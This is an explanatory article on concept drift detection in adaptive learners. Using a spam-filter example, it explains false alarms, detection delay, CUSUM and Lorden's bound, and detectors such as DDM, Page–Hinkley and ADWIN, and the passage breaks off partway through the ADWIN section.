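# False alarms, missed drifts, detection delay and noise in learners that adapt to changing data

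## What must a learner decide when its data may have changed?

Machine-learning programs work out a rule from past examples and apply it to new cases. A spam filter, for example, learns from e-mails that people have already sorted, then sorts new ones. The rule stays reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones, and often they stop doing so because spammers change their wording, shoppers change their habits, or a factory sensor wears out. Computer scientists call such a change *concept drift*, or drift for short, and since the 1980s they have studied how a program can detect it and how it should respond.

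A learner must decide when to retrain. A run of mistakes may mean that the data has changed, but any imperfect rule also makes several mistakes in a row now and then by chance. A learner that retrains after every such run throws away sound knowledge, while one that waits until it is certain keeps making avoidable mistakes.

The usual setting for the problem is a *data stream*, a sequence of observations that the program processes as they arrive. The observation at time $t$ is a pair $(x_t, y_t)$, where the input $x_t$ is what the program receives (the text of an e-mail) and the label $y_t$ is the right answer (spam or not spam). An *adaptive learner* is a model together with the rule for updating or retraining it as data arrive. Labels come after the prediction, sometimes long after. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of credit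 scoring, where a lender who predicts bankruptcy within a year has to wait the year to find out.

### Testing before training

A stream has no natural end at which to hold an examination, so researchers mostly score an adaptive learner as it goes. In *test-then-train evaluation* (another name is prequential evaluation) each new observation first tests the model and only then trains it, so that the model never meets a test item whose answer it has already learned. After $i$ observations the score is

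$$E_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{k=1}^{i} L(y_k, \hat{y}_k),$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction and the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. $E_i$ is then simply the share of predictions that have been wrong so far.

An average of a learner's errors over the whole past changes slowly, so it can be slow to reveal drift. In *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013) ran a standard change detector on such averages for two learning algorithms and four artificial streams, each with one abrupt drift. The detector missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations, and in the eighth it took 19,698 observations on average to detect it. When they gave old errors steadily less weight, the average delay in that eighth combination fell to 836 observations.

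Test-then-train evaluation scores the learner as a whole. Scoring the drift detector inside it requires knowing when the drifts actually occurred, and real streams do not come with that information. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) starts from this problem.

### Drift and its kinds

Write $P_t(x, y)$ for the probability distribution from which the observation at time $t$ comes. Drift has occurred between times $t$ and $u$ if

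$$P_t(x, y) \neq P_u(x, y).$$

Researchers call each such distribution a *concept*, hence the name *concept drift*. The distribution factors as $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how probable each label is given the input. Either factor can change.

*Real drift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. In an example from the survey by Gama and colleagues, a program selects property news for a reader who is looking for an apartment. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to this reader and articles on holiday homes are not. Then the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, and the same articles need the opposite labels. *Virtual drift* is a change in $P(x)$ that leaves $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged. For example, a new editor changes the style of the news site's articles, but the reader's interests stay the same.

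Virtual drift can still do harm. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates virtual drift that concentrates the inputs in a region the model has already learned from virtual drift that brings in inputs from regions it has not seen. In unseen regions the model's predictions are guesses, even though none of its old answers has become wrong. A program can detect a change in $P(x)$ without any labels, while a change in $P(y \mid x)$ typically shows only once labels arrive. Virtual drift also has many other names in the literature. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found it called temporary drift, sampling shift and feature change, among others.

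Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. In *abrupt* drift, one concept replaces another at once, as when the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought, an example from *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). In *incremental* drift, a single concept changes in small steps, like the readings of a sensor that slowly wears out. *Gradual* drift is easy to confuse with incremental drift, but it involves two concepts that are both active for a while, with the new one supplying more and more of the observations. An example is the news reader whose interest shifts from houses to holiday homes but who keeps going back to house news for some weeks. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) also distinguishes incremental from gradual drift, and gives the seasons as an example of *recurring* drift, in which an old concept comes back.

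A single outlier is not drift. To exclude such cases, Bayram and colleagues adopt an extra condition from earlier work, which counts a change as drift only if the new concept lasts for more than one time step.

### The detect-and-retrain loop

A learner that detects drift and then retrains goes round the following loop once for every observation.

1. The model predicts a label $\hat{y}_t$ for the input $x_t$.
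2. The true label $y_t$ arrives.
3. A *drift detector* updates some statistic of the stream, very often the recent error rate.
4. The detector compares the statistic with a threshold.
5. If the statistic has crossed the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the learner *resets*, which means that it replaces the current model with one that it trains only on recent data. Otherwise the learner keeps the model, perhaps after training it on the new pair, and waits for the next input.

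A well-known early version, from Gama, Medas and colleagues in *Learning with Drift Detection*, sets two thresholds for the learner's error rate. Crossing the lower one triggers a warning. If the error rate then crosses the higher one, the learner trains a new model using only the observations since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, the learner treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. This method can greatly reduce errors. In one of the paper's artificial streams, objects vary in size, colour and shape, and the rule for labelling them switches abruptly twice. A neural network ended that stream with an error rate of 35.1% without the detector and 0.2% with it. The detector does not always help, however. On another abruptly changing stream, a perceptron (a simple linear model) ended with an error rate of 10.0% without the detector and 11.1% with it.

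Other learners have no detector and update continually, for instance by retraining at fixed intervals on the latest observations. They need no alarm threshold, but they forget old data at the same rate whether or not the data is changing.

### Ten errors in twenty predictions

Suppose that the two-class spam filter gets 20% of its predictions wrong, and that a drift would raise this to 30%. The filter has made ten errors in its last twenty predictions, and the learner must decide whether the drift has begun.

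If the predictions are independent and the error rate $p$ is constant, the number of errors in $n$ predictions follows the binomial distribution, and the measured error rate varies by chance around $p$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.2$ and $n = 20$, the standard deviation is about nine percentage points, almost as much as the ten-point rise that the detector has to find.

| In a block of twenty predictions | No drift (20% errors) | After drift (30% errors) |
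|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of exactly ten errors | 0.20% | 3.1% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | 0.26% | 4.8% |
| Chance of six or more errors | 20% | 58% |

Ten errors in a block of twenty predictions are about fifteen times as probable after the drift as before it, but this is not decisive evidence of drift when many blocks are checked. In 10,000 predictions there are 500 such blocks, and even with no drift, the probability that at least one contains ten or more errors is 73%.

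The probability that drift has begun also depends heavily on how common drift is. If the odds before the block were 1 to 100 that drift had already begun, ten errors raise them to about 15 to 100, a probability of 13%. If the odds were 1 to 9, the same ten errors would raise the probability to 63%. Even after a real drift, fewer than one block in twenty has ten or more errors. A typical block then has about six, but a fifth of blocks have at least six when nothing has changed.

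### Four ways of going wrong

Suppose the filter has a crude detector that raises an alarm at the end of any block of twenty observations with ten or more errors. Let $T$ be the number of observations before the drift, and let $\tau$ be the observation at which the detector raises the alarm.

A *false alarm* is an alarm when no drift has occurred, so that $\tau \leq T$. The standard measure is the *average run length*, or ARL, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing ever changes:

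$$\mathrm{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau],$$

where the subscript $\infty$ means that the drift never comes. Its inverse, $1/\mathrm{ARL}$, is the *false alarm rate*. The crude detector has an ARL of about 7,700 predictions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, followed the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from game to game, with a threshold that guaranteed an ARL of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. Their alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. Some researchers prefer to cap the probability that a false alarm ever comes, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau < \infty)$. This is a stricter demand, and the price is often a longer delay, according to Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*.

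*Detection delay* is the number of observations between the start of the drift and the alarm, $\tau - T$. Researchers usually report its average over the cases in which no false alarm came first, $\mathbb{E}[\tau - T \mid \tau > T]$. After the drift, each block has a 4.8% chance of setting off the crude detector, so the alarm takes about 21 blocks on average, or 417 predictions, if the drift starts with a new block. In that time the filter makes about 42 more errors than it would have without the drift.

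A *missed drift* is a drift that raises no alarm within the time allowed. If $\delta_{\max}$ is the longest delay that the user will accept, the detector has missed the drift when $\tau - T > \delta_{\max}$. The miss rate therefore depends on the user's choice of $\delta_{\max}$. For the same drift, the crude detector has a miss rate of 37% when $\delta_{\max}$ is 400 predictions and 9% when it is 1,000.

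*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) sets a sharp cutoff for detecting a drift. An alarm on the last permitted observation counts as a correct detection. If the alarm comes one observation later, it counts as false, and the drift counts as missed unless another alarm came in time. For a gradual drift, the framework measures the permitted delay from the end of the transition, which gives the detector the whole transition as extra time.

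The fourth way of going wrong is to react to *noise*, random variation that occurs while the distribution stays the same. The uneven run of the filter's errors is noise. So is *label noise*, random errors in the recorded labels, as when a user clicks the spam button by accident. A detector is robust to noise if its ARL stays long on noisy streams as well as on clean ones. In the notation of Saha and Ramdas, let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all distributions that the stream might have, noisy ones included, and require

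$$\inf_{R \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{\infty}_{R}[\tau] \geq A.$$

Even under the least favourable distribution $R$, the average wait for a false alarm (the ARL) must then be at least $A$ observations. A detector that never raises an alarm meets this requirement, so robustness is useful only if the delay is also short. Shortening the delay tends to make false alarms more frequent. If the filter's detector needs six errors in a block instead of ten, the average delay falls from 417 predictions to 34, but the ARL falls from 7,700 to about 100.

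## Why does a detector with fewer false alarms react later?

Raising the crude detector's limit from six errors in a block to ten made its false alarms much rarer and its alarms much later. Some of that delay was avoidable. The detector judges each block of twenty predictions alone, so eight errors in one block and nine in the next don't trigger an alarm. A detector that carries evidence from one block to the next does far better. Even the best possible detector reacts later if its false alarms must be rarer, and statisticians have known since the 1970s roughly how much later. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review the work of Gary Lorden, who first proved this result.

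### The evidence in one observation

Let $f_0$ be the distribution of the observations before the drift and $f_1$ the distribution after it. For the spam filter, the observation $X$ is simply whether a prediction was wrong, and the chance of an error is 0.2 under $f_0$ and 0.3 under $f_1$. The *log-likelihood ratio*

$$\ell(X) = \ln\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}$$

measures how strongly one observation favours "the drift has happened" over "nothing has changed". An error scores $\ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.4055$ and a correct prediction scores $\ln(0.7/0.8) = -0.1335$. If the observations are independent, their scores add. Ten errors and ten correct predictions come to 2.72, and $e^{2.72}$ is about 15, which is why ten errors in twenty predictions were fifteen times as probable after the drift as before it.

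After the drift the average score per prediction is

$$D = 0.3 \times 0.4055 - 0.7 \times 0.1335 = 0.0282.$$

This is the KL divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$, the average evidence per observation that the new distribution has replaced the old. Before the drift, the average score is about $-0.0257$. A running total of the scores therefore tends to fall before the error rate goes up and rise afterwards.

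### CUSUM

In the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart introduced charts for factory inspection that raise an alarm when the latest measurement or batch falls outside set limits. The crude detector is a chart of this kind. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (*CUSUM*) procedure, which also uses the earlier measurements.

1. Start with $W_0 = 0$.
2. When observation $n$ arrives, compute its score $\ell(X_n)$.
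3. Add the score to the running total, and if the result is below zero, put it back to zero: $W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n))$.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as $W_n$ reaches the threshold $b$.

The floor at zero matters because nobody knows when the drift will start. Without it, a filter that had worked well for a year would have a large negative total, which new errors would have to cancel before an alarm could occur. With the floor, $W_n$ equals the largest total from starting the sum at any past observation, or zero if every such total is negative. CUSUM thus uses the starting point that gives the strongest evidence of drift.

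In the spam filter, one error lifts $W$ from 0 to 0.41, and three correct predictions bring it almost exactly back. $W$ tends to rise only if more than about a quarter of the predictions are wrong. The scores are so close to a ratio of three to one that the filter's owner could simply add 3 points for an error and take off 1 for a correct prediction. With whole points, one can also work out the average waiting times exactly:

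| Alarm at | ARL with 20% errors | Average delay after a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 39 points | about 9,800 predictions | 162 predictions |
| 55 points | about 95,000 | 242 |
| 71 points | about 900,000 | 322 |

The delays assume that $W$ is at zero when the drift begins. With the alarm set at 38 points, the ARL is about 8,500 and the delay is 157. The crude detector had a shorter ARL, 7,700, and a longer delay, 417.

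### Exponential gains, proportional costs

In the table, each increase of sixteen in $b$ adds 80 predictions to the delay and multiplies the ARL by more than nine. The delay grows because $W$ climbs by about $D$ per observation after the drift, so it takes about $b/D$ observations to reach $b$.

Before the drift, $W$ can reach $b$ only by chance. Suppose a test starts adding up scores at some fixed observation and never stops. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio, which is $e$ to the power of the total score, has an average of exactly 1 at every step. Because the ratio is also never negative, it has a chance of at most $e^{-b}$ of ever reaching $e^b$, which is the same as the total score reaching $b$. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that Lorden viewed CUSUM as a series of such tests, with a new one starting at each observation and the alarm going off when any of them reaches $b$.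 He proved that if each test has a chance of at most $e^{-b}$ of ever giving a false alarm, the ARL of the series is at least $e^b$. A threshold of $b = \ln g$ therefore guarantees an ARL of at least $g$, and adding 2.3 to the threshold multiplies that guarantee by about ten.

The pattern also holds in other examples. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a related method, Shiryaev's, which assumes a known chance of drift at each step (1% here). The drift raised the mean of normally distributed observations by one standard deviation. Raising the threshold cut the probability of a false alarm from 12% to about 6 in a million, a factor of more than 20,000, but increased the average delay only from 7 observations to 28. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, plotted CUSUM's delay against the logarithm of its ARL for a rise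 of half a standard deviation and got a straight line with slope $1/D$.

A single run can differ greatly from the average. The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, shows CUSUM on one simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations after it occurs. With a threshold of 1, it gives a false alarm at observation 112. $D$ is only 0.005 for a rise this small, and the average delay at a threshold of 2 is about 250, so the delay of 60 in this run was lucky.

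### The limit that no detector can beat

CUSUM is one method, and a cleverer one might conceivably escape the trade-off. Lorden proved in 1971 that none can, at least when false alarms are rare. If a detector's ARL is at least $g$, then its worst-case expected delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln g}{D},$$

with an error that becomes negligible, in proportion, as $g$ grows. Tze Leung Lai later proved the same bound for a milder definition of the worst case. The argument below follows the version of the proof that Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, give.

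1. Cut the stream into windows of $m$ observations. If the ARL is at least $g$, there must be some window in which the chance of a false alarm, given that none came earlier, is at most $m/g$. If the chance were higher in every window, the average wait for a false alarm would be shorter than $g$.
2. Let the drift begin at the start of that quiet window. The data up to that point are the same as if no drift were coming.
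3. Any sequence of observations whose scores total $L$ is $e^L$ times as probable after the drift as without it. So the chance that the detector raises an alarm in the window on evidence of $c$ or less is at most $e^c \times m/g$.
4. Take $c$ slightly below $\ln g$, and let $m$ grow only in proportion to $\ln g$. As $g$ increases, $e^c \times m/g$ shrinks towards zero, so an alarm on that little evidence becomes very unlikely.
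5. The detector could still raise an alarm on more evidence than $c$, but the observations have to supply it. Evidence builds up at about $D$ per observation, so if $m$ is slightly below $c/D$, the total is very unlikely to pass $c$ within the window.
6. The detector therefore almost certainly stays silent for the whole window, which is nearly $\ln(g)/D$ observations long.

A detector that rarely stops in a short window without a drift must, then, collect about $\ln g$ of evidence before it can afford to stop. Only a larger $D$, meaning a bigger change or a more informative statistic, makes that evidence arrive sooner. (Label noise makes $D$ smaller, as a later section explains.)

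Knowing how common drift is also speeds detection a little. In Shiryaev's setting, where drift has a fixed chance $\rho$ of starting at each observation, Veeravalli and Banerjee show that evidence builds up at rate $D + |\ln(1-\rho)|$. If drift starts about once in a hundred predictions, the filter's rate rises from 0.028 to 0.038, but if it starts once in ten thousand, the gain is negligible.

### What "worst case" means

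The delay depends on when the drift starts and on what the detector has seen just before. Lorden's measure takes the worst case over both, with the drift starting at the worst moment, straight after the least helpful observations possible. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure that still takes the worst starting time but averages over the earlier observations, given that no false alarm has come. Veeravalli and Banerjee report George Moustakides's interpretation of the difference. Lorden's measure corresponds to an adversary who watches the data and uses them to choose when the drift starts, and Pollak's to one who knows only how the detector performs in general.

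The two measures are equal for CUSUM because the worst case is always $W = 0$ when the drift begins. Any higher value is already closer to the alarm threshold.

Lorden had shown only that CUSUM reaches the bound as the ARL grows without limit. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, on Lorden's measure, no detector with the same ARL has a smaller worst-case delay than CUSUM. This holds for every ARL, if the threshold gives exactly the required ARL. The theorem assumes independent observations and known distributions, and it concerns only the worst case. Halme and Koivunen compared CUSUM with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. With both set to an ARL of 1,000, CUSUM had the smaller maximum delay, but Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when the drift came later in the stream. CUSUM may therefore not be the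 best choice for an owner who expects a long quiet period before any drift.

### The spam filter's delays

The formula $\ln(g)/D$ is a *first-order approximation*, which keeps only the term that dominates when the ARL is very long. For the filter's rise from 20% to 30% errors, it gives a delay of about 327 predictions at an ARL of 10,000 and 409 at an ARL of 100,000, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 82 predictions to the delay.

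Small drifts take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises only from 20% to 22%, $D$ falls to 0.00122, and the first-order delay at an ARL of 10,000 is about 7,500 predictions. The delay is 23 times as long for a rise one-fifth as large, because $D$ is roughly proportional to the square of the change.

These first-order figures are too high for ARLs of this size. The whole-point CUSUM has a delay of about 163 predictions at an ARL of 10,000, half the first-order figure, and about 244 at an ARL of 100,000. For the rise to 22%, a standard approximation that treats $W$ as a continuous random walk gives a delay of roughly 1,500 predictions at an ARL of 10,000, a fifth of the first-order figure.

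This is consistent with the lower bound, which holds only in the limit. In step 1 of the argument, the chance of a false alarm in the window can be as high as $m/g$, so the detector needs about $\ln(g/m)$ of evidence rather than $\ln g$. The difference is negligible in the limit, but with $g$ at 10,000 and windows of 150 observations it is more than half of $\ln g$.

CUSUM's guarantee is loose for a related reason. Neighbouring starting points share most of their observations, so when one of Lorden's tests gives a false alarm, many others usually do too. False alarms therefore come in clumps, with longer gaps between the clumps than the guarantee implies. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) shows that the ARL is close to $e^b/(D\zeta^2)$ for large $b$, where $\zeta$ is a number below 1 that corrects for how far $W$ overshoots the threshold. For the filter, the factor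 $1/D$ alone is 35. Setting $b = \ln 10{,}000 = 9.21$ to guarantee an ARL of 10,000 therefore gives an actual ARL of more than 400,000, and the delay is about 290 predictions instead of 163.

The first-order formula predicts differences in delay more reliably than the delays themselves. The filter's delay rises by about 82 predictions for each tenfold increase in ARL, whichever way one calculates it. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) reports the same pattern in simulated data with correlated observations, where the true delays differed from the first-order line by a constant amount.

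### When observations depend on one another

The calculations so far assume that the observations are independent, but a real filter's errors tend to cluster, for instance when a spammer sends the same new message to many people. Lai extended the theory to dependent data. Each score then uses the probability of an observation given all the earlier ones, and the long-run average score per observation replaces $D$. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, with these changes, the lower bound still holds and a version of CUSUM still reaches it as the ARL grows.

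This helps only if the detector has a good model of the dependence. A detector that wrongly assumes independence counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose every e-mail reaches the filter twice and the filter gets both copies right or both wrong. CUSUM then scores every error double, which has the same effect as halving the threshold. The detector with $b = 9.21$, whose ARL was over 400,000, would have an ARL below 10,000. Because the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, a modest misjudgement of the evidence can greatly shorten it.

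### When the distributions are unknown

CUSUM also requires both error rates, but the rate after a drift is not known in advance. A CUSUM with scores chosen for a rise to 30% reacts only slowly to a smaller rise. Its total tends to grow only when more than about a quarter of the predictions are wrong, so at 22% errors it tends to fall and reaches the threshold only by chance. With the threshold at 39 points, the average wait is about 2,300 predictions, against roughly 1,500 for a CUSUM designed for 22%.

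One response is to design for the hardest case. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) assume that the distribution after the change belongs to a known family with a *least favourable* member, and build their detector around that member. To first order, this makes the worst-case delay over the family as small as possible. An owner who wants to catch any rise to 25% or more would set the scores for 25%. By the first-order formula, at an ARL of 10,000, the detector would then take about 1,250 predictions to detect a rise to 25%. It would take about 420 to detect a rise to 30%, compared with 327 if the scores were set for 30%.

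Another response, from Lorden's 1971 paper, is to compute the total for every candidate distribution and use the largest. This *generalised likelihood ratio* method matches the first-order delay of a CUSUM that knows the true distribution. But it has no simple update rule like CUSUM's, so the detector must store past observations and reprocess them at every step. Lai showed that a limited window of recent observations is enough if its length suits the required ARL.

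Ram and Ramdas, in February 2026, extended the lower bound to cases where the distribution before the drift is unknown as well. They assume only that it belongs to some set $\mathcal{P}$, such as all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with a mean of at most $\mu$. If the ARL must be at least $g$ for every member of $\mathcal{P}$, then for a new distribution $Q$ the delay is at least about

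$$\frac{\ln g}{\mathrm{KL_{inf}}(Q, \mathcal{P})},$$

where $\mathrm{KL_{inf}}$ is the smallest KL divergence of $Q$ from any member of $\mathcal{P}$. The detector has to rule out the old distribution that most resembles the new one.

For quantities between 0 and 1, such as errors, they also built a detector that reaches this bound as $g$ grows. It replaces the likelihood ratio of each observation $x$ with the payoff of a bet that the mean has risen above $\mu$:

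$$L_\lambda(x) = 1 + \lambda\left(\frac{x}{\mu} - 1\right),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the bettor's money at stake. While the mean is at most $\mu$, the bet does not gain money on average, and this is enough to control false alarms without knowing anything else about the distribution. Since nobody knows the best stake in advance, the detector spreads its money over many values of $\lambda$. It combines the payoffs by the Shiryaev–Roberts rule and raises an alarm when the result reaches $g$. (It is an example of the e-detectors of Shin and colleagues, which a later section takes up.)

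With $\mu = 0.2$ and a stake of one eighth, the bet multiplies its money by 1.5 after an error and by 0.875 after a correct prediction. These factors are exactly the likelihood ratios 0.3/0.2 and 0.7/0.8, so the detector includes the right test for a rise to 30% without being given that rate. Not knowing the rate adds a delay that becomes negligible relative to the total delay as the ARL grows. The added delay matters at practical ARLs because only part of the money is on the right stake. If that part is 1%, the right bet may need to grow a hundred times larger, which takes an extra 4.6 of evidence, or up to 163 more predictions. The method still needs independent observations and a known limit $\mu$ on the old error rate.

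### A limit on false alarms over a fixed period

An ARL is an average, so it can mislead someone who cares about one particular period. With a constant threshold, false alarms occur roughly at random, so a detector with an ARL of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 predictions without drift. That chance approaches 100% as the period gets longer.

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, therefore fix a period of $N$ observations, the *horizon*, and limit the probability of any false alarm within it to $\alpha$. In place of the average delay they use *latency*, the smallest number $d$ such that, wherever in the period the drift begins, the chance of a delay of $d$ or more is at most $\beta$. They prove that for large $N$ the latency of any detector is at least about

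$$\frac{1}{K}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln(1-\alpha-\beta)\right],$$

where $K$ is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the drift and is larger than $D$. The trade-off is again logarithmic, and the horizon now appears in it too.

Their detector for known distributions is CUSUM with a threshold that rises slowly over time,

$$b_n = \ln\left(\frac{c_r\, n^r}{\alpha}\right), \quad r > 1, \quad c_r = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} i^{-r}.$$

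Under this rule, the test that starts at observation $n$ has a false-alarm chance of at most $\alpha/(c_r n^r)$. These chances add up to at most $\alpha$ however long the stream runs, so the owner does not need to know $N$ in advance. The rule's latency grows in proportion to $\ln N$, like the lower bound, but the constant factors can differ widely. For the filter, with $N = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.01$ and $r = 1.1$, the lower bound is about 230 predictions, while their theorem guarantees a latency of about 1,700.

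If both distributions are unknown, the detector must first see enough data to learn what normal looks like. Huang and Veeravalli require a stretch of at least

$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\beta_N$$

observations without drift at the start, where $\Delta$ is the change in the mean, $\sigma^2$ limits the spread of the data and $\beta_N$ is the detector's threshold at the horizon. With the filter's numbers this comes to about 15,000 predictions, more than the whole horizon of 10,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

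In an earlier conference paper, *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) simulated 200,000 trials in which the mean rose by one standard deviation, with horizons from 5,000 to 100,000. Latency grew with the logarithm of the horizon, in line with the theory, and with both distributions unknown it stayed well below the guaranteed level. Not knowing the new distribution made detection somewhat slower than CUSUM with the rising threshold, and not knowing the old one either added a larger delay. A learner that has just reset is in that position because it has few observations from which to estimate its normal error rate.

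## How do the standard detectors set the balance?

CUSUM needs the error rates before and after the drift, which are usually unknown. The common detectors instead estimate the normal rate from the stream itself. Most of them track the model's errors, with $x_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and $x_i = 0$ for a right one. Bayram and colleagues describe these error-based detectors as the largest group and say their main weakness is that they need the true labels quickly. Each detector described below has a setting that trades false alarms against delay, but only ECDD lets its user choose an ARL directly.

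### DDM

The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM) is the two-threshold method of Gama and colleagues. After $i$ predictions it computes the error rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard deviation, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores the pair $(p_{\min}, s_{\min})$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It gives a warning when

$$p_i + s_i \geq p_{\min} + 2\,s_{\min}$$

and an alarm when

$$p_i + s_i \geq p_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}.$$

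The multiples 2 and 3 are its settings. Higher multiples mean fewer false alarms and longer delays.

Suppose the spam filter makes errors at exactly the expected rate, 20% for the first 1,000 predictions and 30% from then on. At the drift, $s_{\min}$ is 1.26 percentage points, which puts the alarm limit at 23.8%. The warning comes after about 150 more predictions and the alarm after about 360. By then the overall error rate has risen only to 22.6%, but adding $s_i$ brings the total to the limit. The new model starts with the roughly 210 observations between warning and alarm, all from the new concept.

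If the stable period lasts 10,000 predictions instead, the limit is tighter, at 21.2%, but the alarm takes about 880 predictions. DDM averages over everything since the last reset, so the old predictions dilute the new errors. The overall rate has to rise by about $2s_{\min}$, or $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ stable predictions, but $k$ new predictions raise it by only about $0.1k/n$, so the delay is close to $8\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. After 100,000 stable predictions it is about 2,600. CUSUM's delay does not depend on the length of the stable period.

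DDM can miss small drifts entirely. If the filter's error rate rises to 22% after 1,000 stable predictions, the overall rate stays well below the 23.8% limit, and only a chance run of errors will set off the alarm. After 10,000 stable predictions, the limit is low enough for DDM to detect the same rise, but detection takes about 8,150 more predictions.

DDM can also raise a false alarm if the filter happens to make unusually few errors early on. The filter has a 2.8% chance of making three errors or fewer in its first 40 predictions. If it makes three, $p_{\min}$ may be 7.5% and the alarm limit 20.0%, which is the filter's normal error rate. If the filter then makes errors at its normal rate, the false alarm comes at about the 176th prediction.

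Gama and colleagues give no ARL for DDM. Their confidence levels of 95% and 99% apply to a single check, and DDM makes a check after every prediction. Their evidence on false alarms is one run on census data from a single point in time, where the concept should be stable. DDM raised no alarms, but one run is weak evidence about the false alarm rate. They have better evidence that DDM selects useful training data. On electricity prices from New South Wales, it kept the last 3,836 examples, and a decision tree trained on them got 10.4% of the final day's predictions wrong, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. The researchers then tried 134 training periods, and none gave a lower error than 10.4%.

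### Page–Hinkley

The *Page–Hinkley test* is a version of CUSUM that replaces the known old error rate with the average so far, $\bar{x}_i$. It keeps the sum

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (x_i - \bar{x}_i - a), \qquad m_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $m_t$ has climbed by $h$ above its lowest value to date. The allowance $a$ is a rise too small to matter, and $h$ is the threshold. Raising either one gives fewer false alarms and later detection.

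With $a = 0.05$ and an average of 20%, an error adds 0.75 and a correct prediction subtracts 0.25. These are a quarter of the 3 points and 1 point in the whole-point CUSUM, so $h = 9.75$ matches that CUSUM with its alarm at 39 points, which had an ARL of about 9,800 and a delay of 162. The match is exact only while the average stays at 20%. After a drift, the new errors raise $\bar{x}_i$, and the new rate gradually becomes the baseline. If the drift follows 1,000 stable predictions, the sum would climb by about 19 at most before falling again, so a test with $h$ set to 20 to avoid false alarms would probably never detect the drift.

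The Page–Hinkley test uses an estimated average, so CUSUM's guarantee doesn't carry over to it. The test is most reliable after a long stable period.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced *ADWIN* (adaptive windowing) in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations and drops the older part whenever it differs too much from the newer part. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change, so the user does not have to guess how fast the data will change.

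1. Add the new observation to the window, which now holds $n$ observations.
2. Consider every way of cutting the window into an older part of $n_0$ observations and a newer part of $n_1$.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$ for some cut, drop observations from the old end.
4. Repeat until no cut shows such a difference.

The threshold is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1},$$

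where the user sets $\delta$, between 0 and 1. A larger $\delta$ lowers the threshold and makes ADWIN more sensitive. The quantity $m$ is always smaller than the smaller part, so a short newer part needs a big difference.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove one bound on false alarms and one on missed drifts. If the mean has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step is at most $\delta$, because each of the fewer than $n$ cuts has a chance of at most $\delta/n$ of showing a false difference. If the true means of the two parts differ by more than $2\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$ at some cut, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or less.

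Both guarantees are weaker than they look. A 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm at each step allows an ARL of about ten predictions, although in practice false alarms are much rarer than the bound allows. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 stable predictions, the guarantee against misses covers the filter's rise to 30% only after about 3,900 new predictions. With 1,000 stable predictions it never covers that rise, because $m$ cannot exceed 1,000 and $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$ stays above five points.

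Practical versions of ADWIN use a tighter threshold that takes account of the variance $\sigma_W^2$ of the data in the window:

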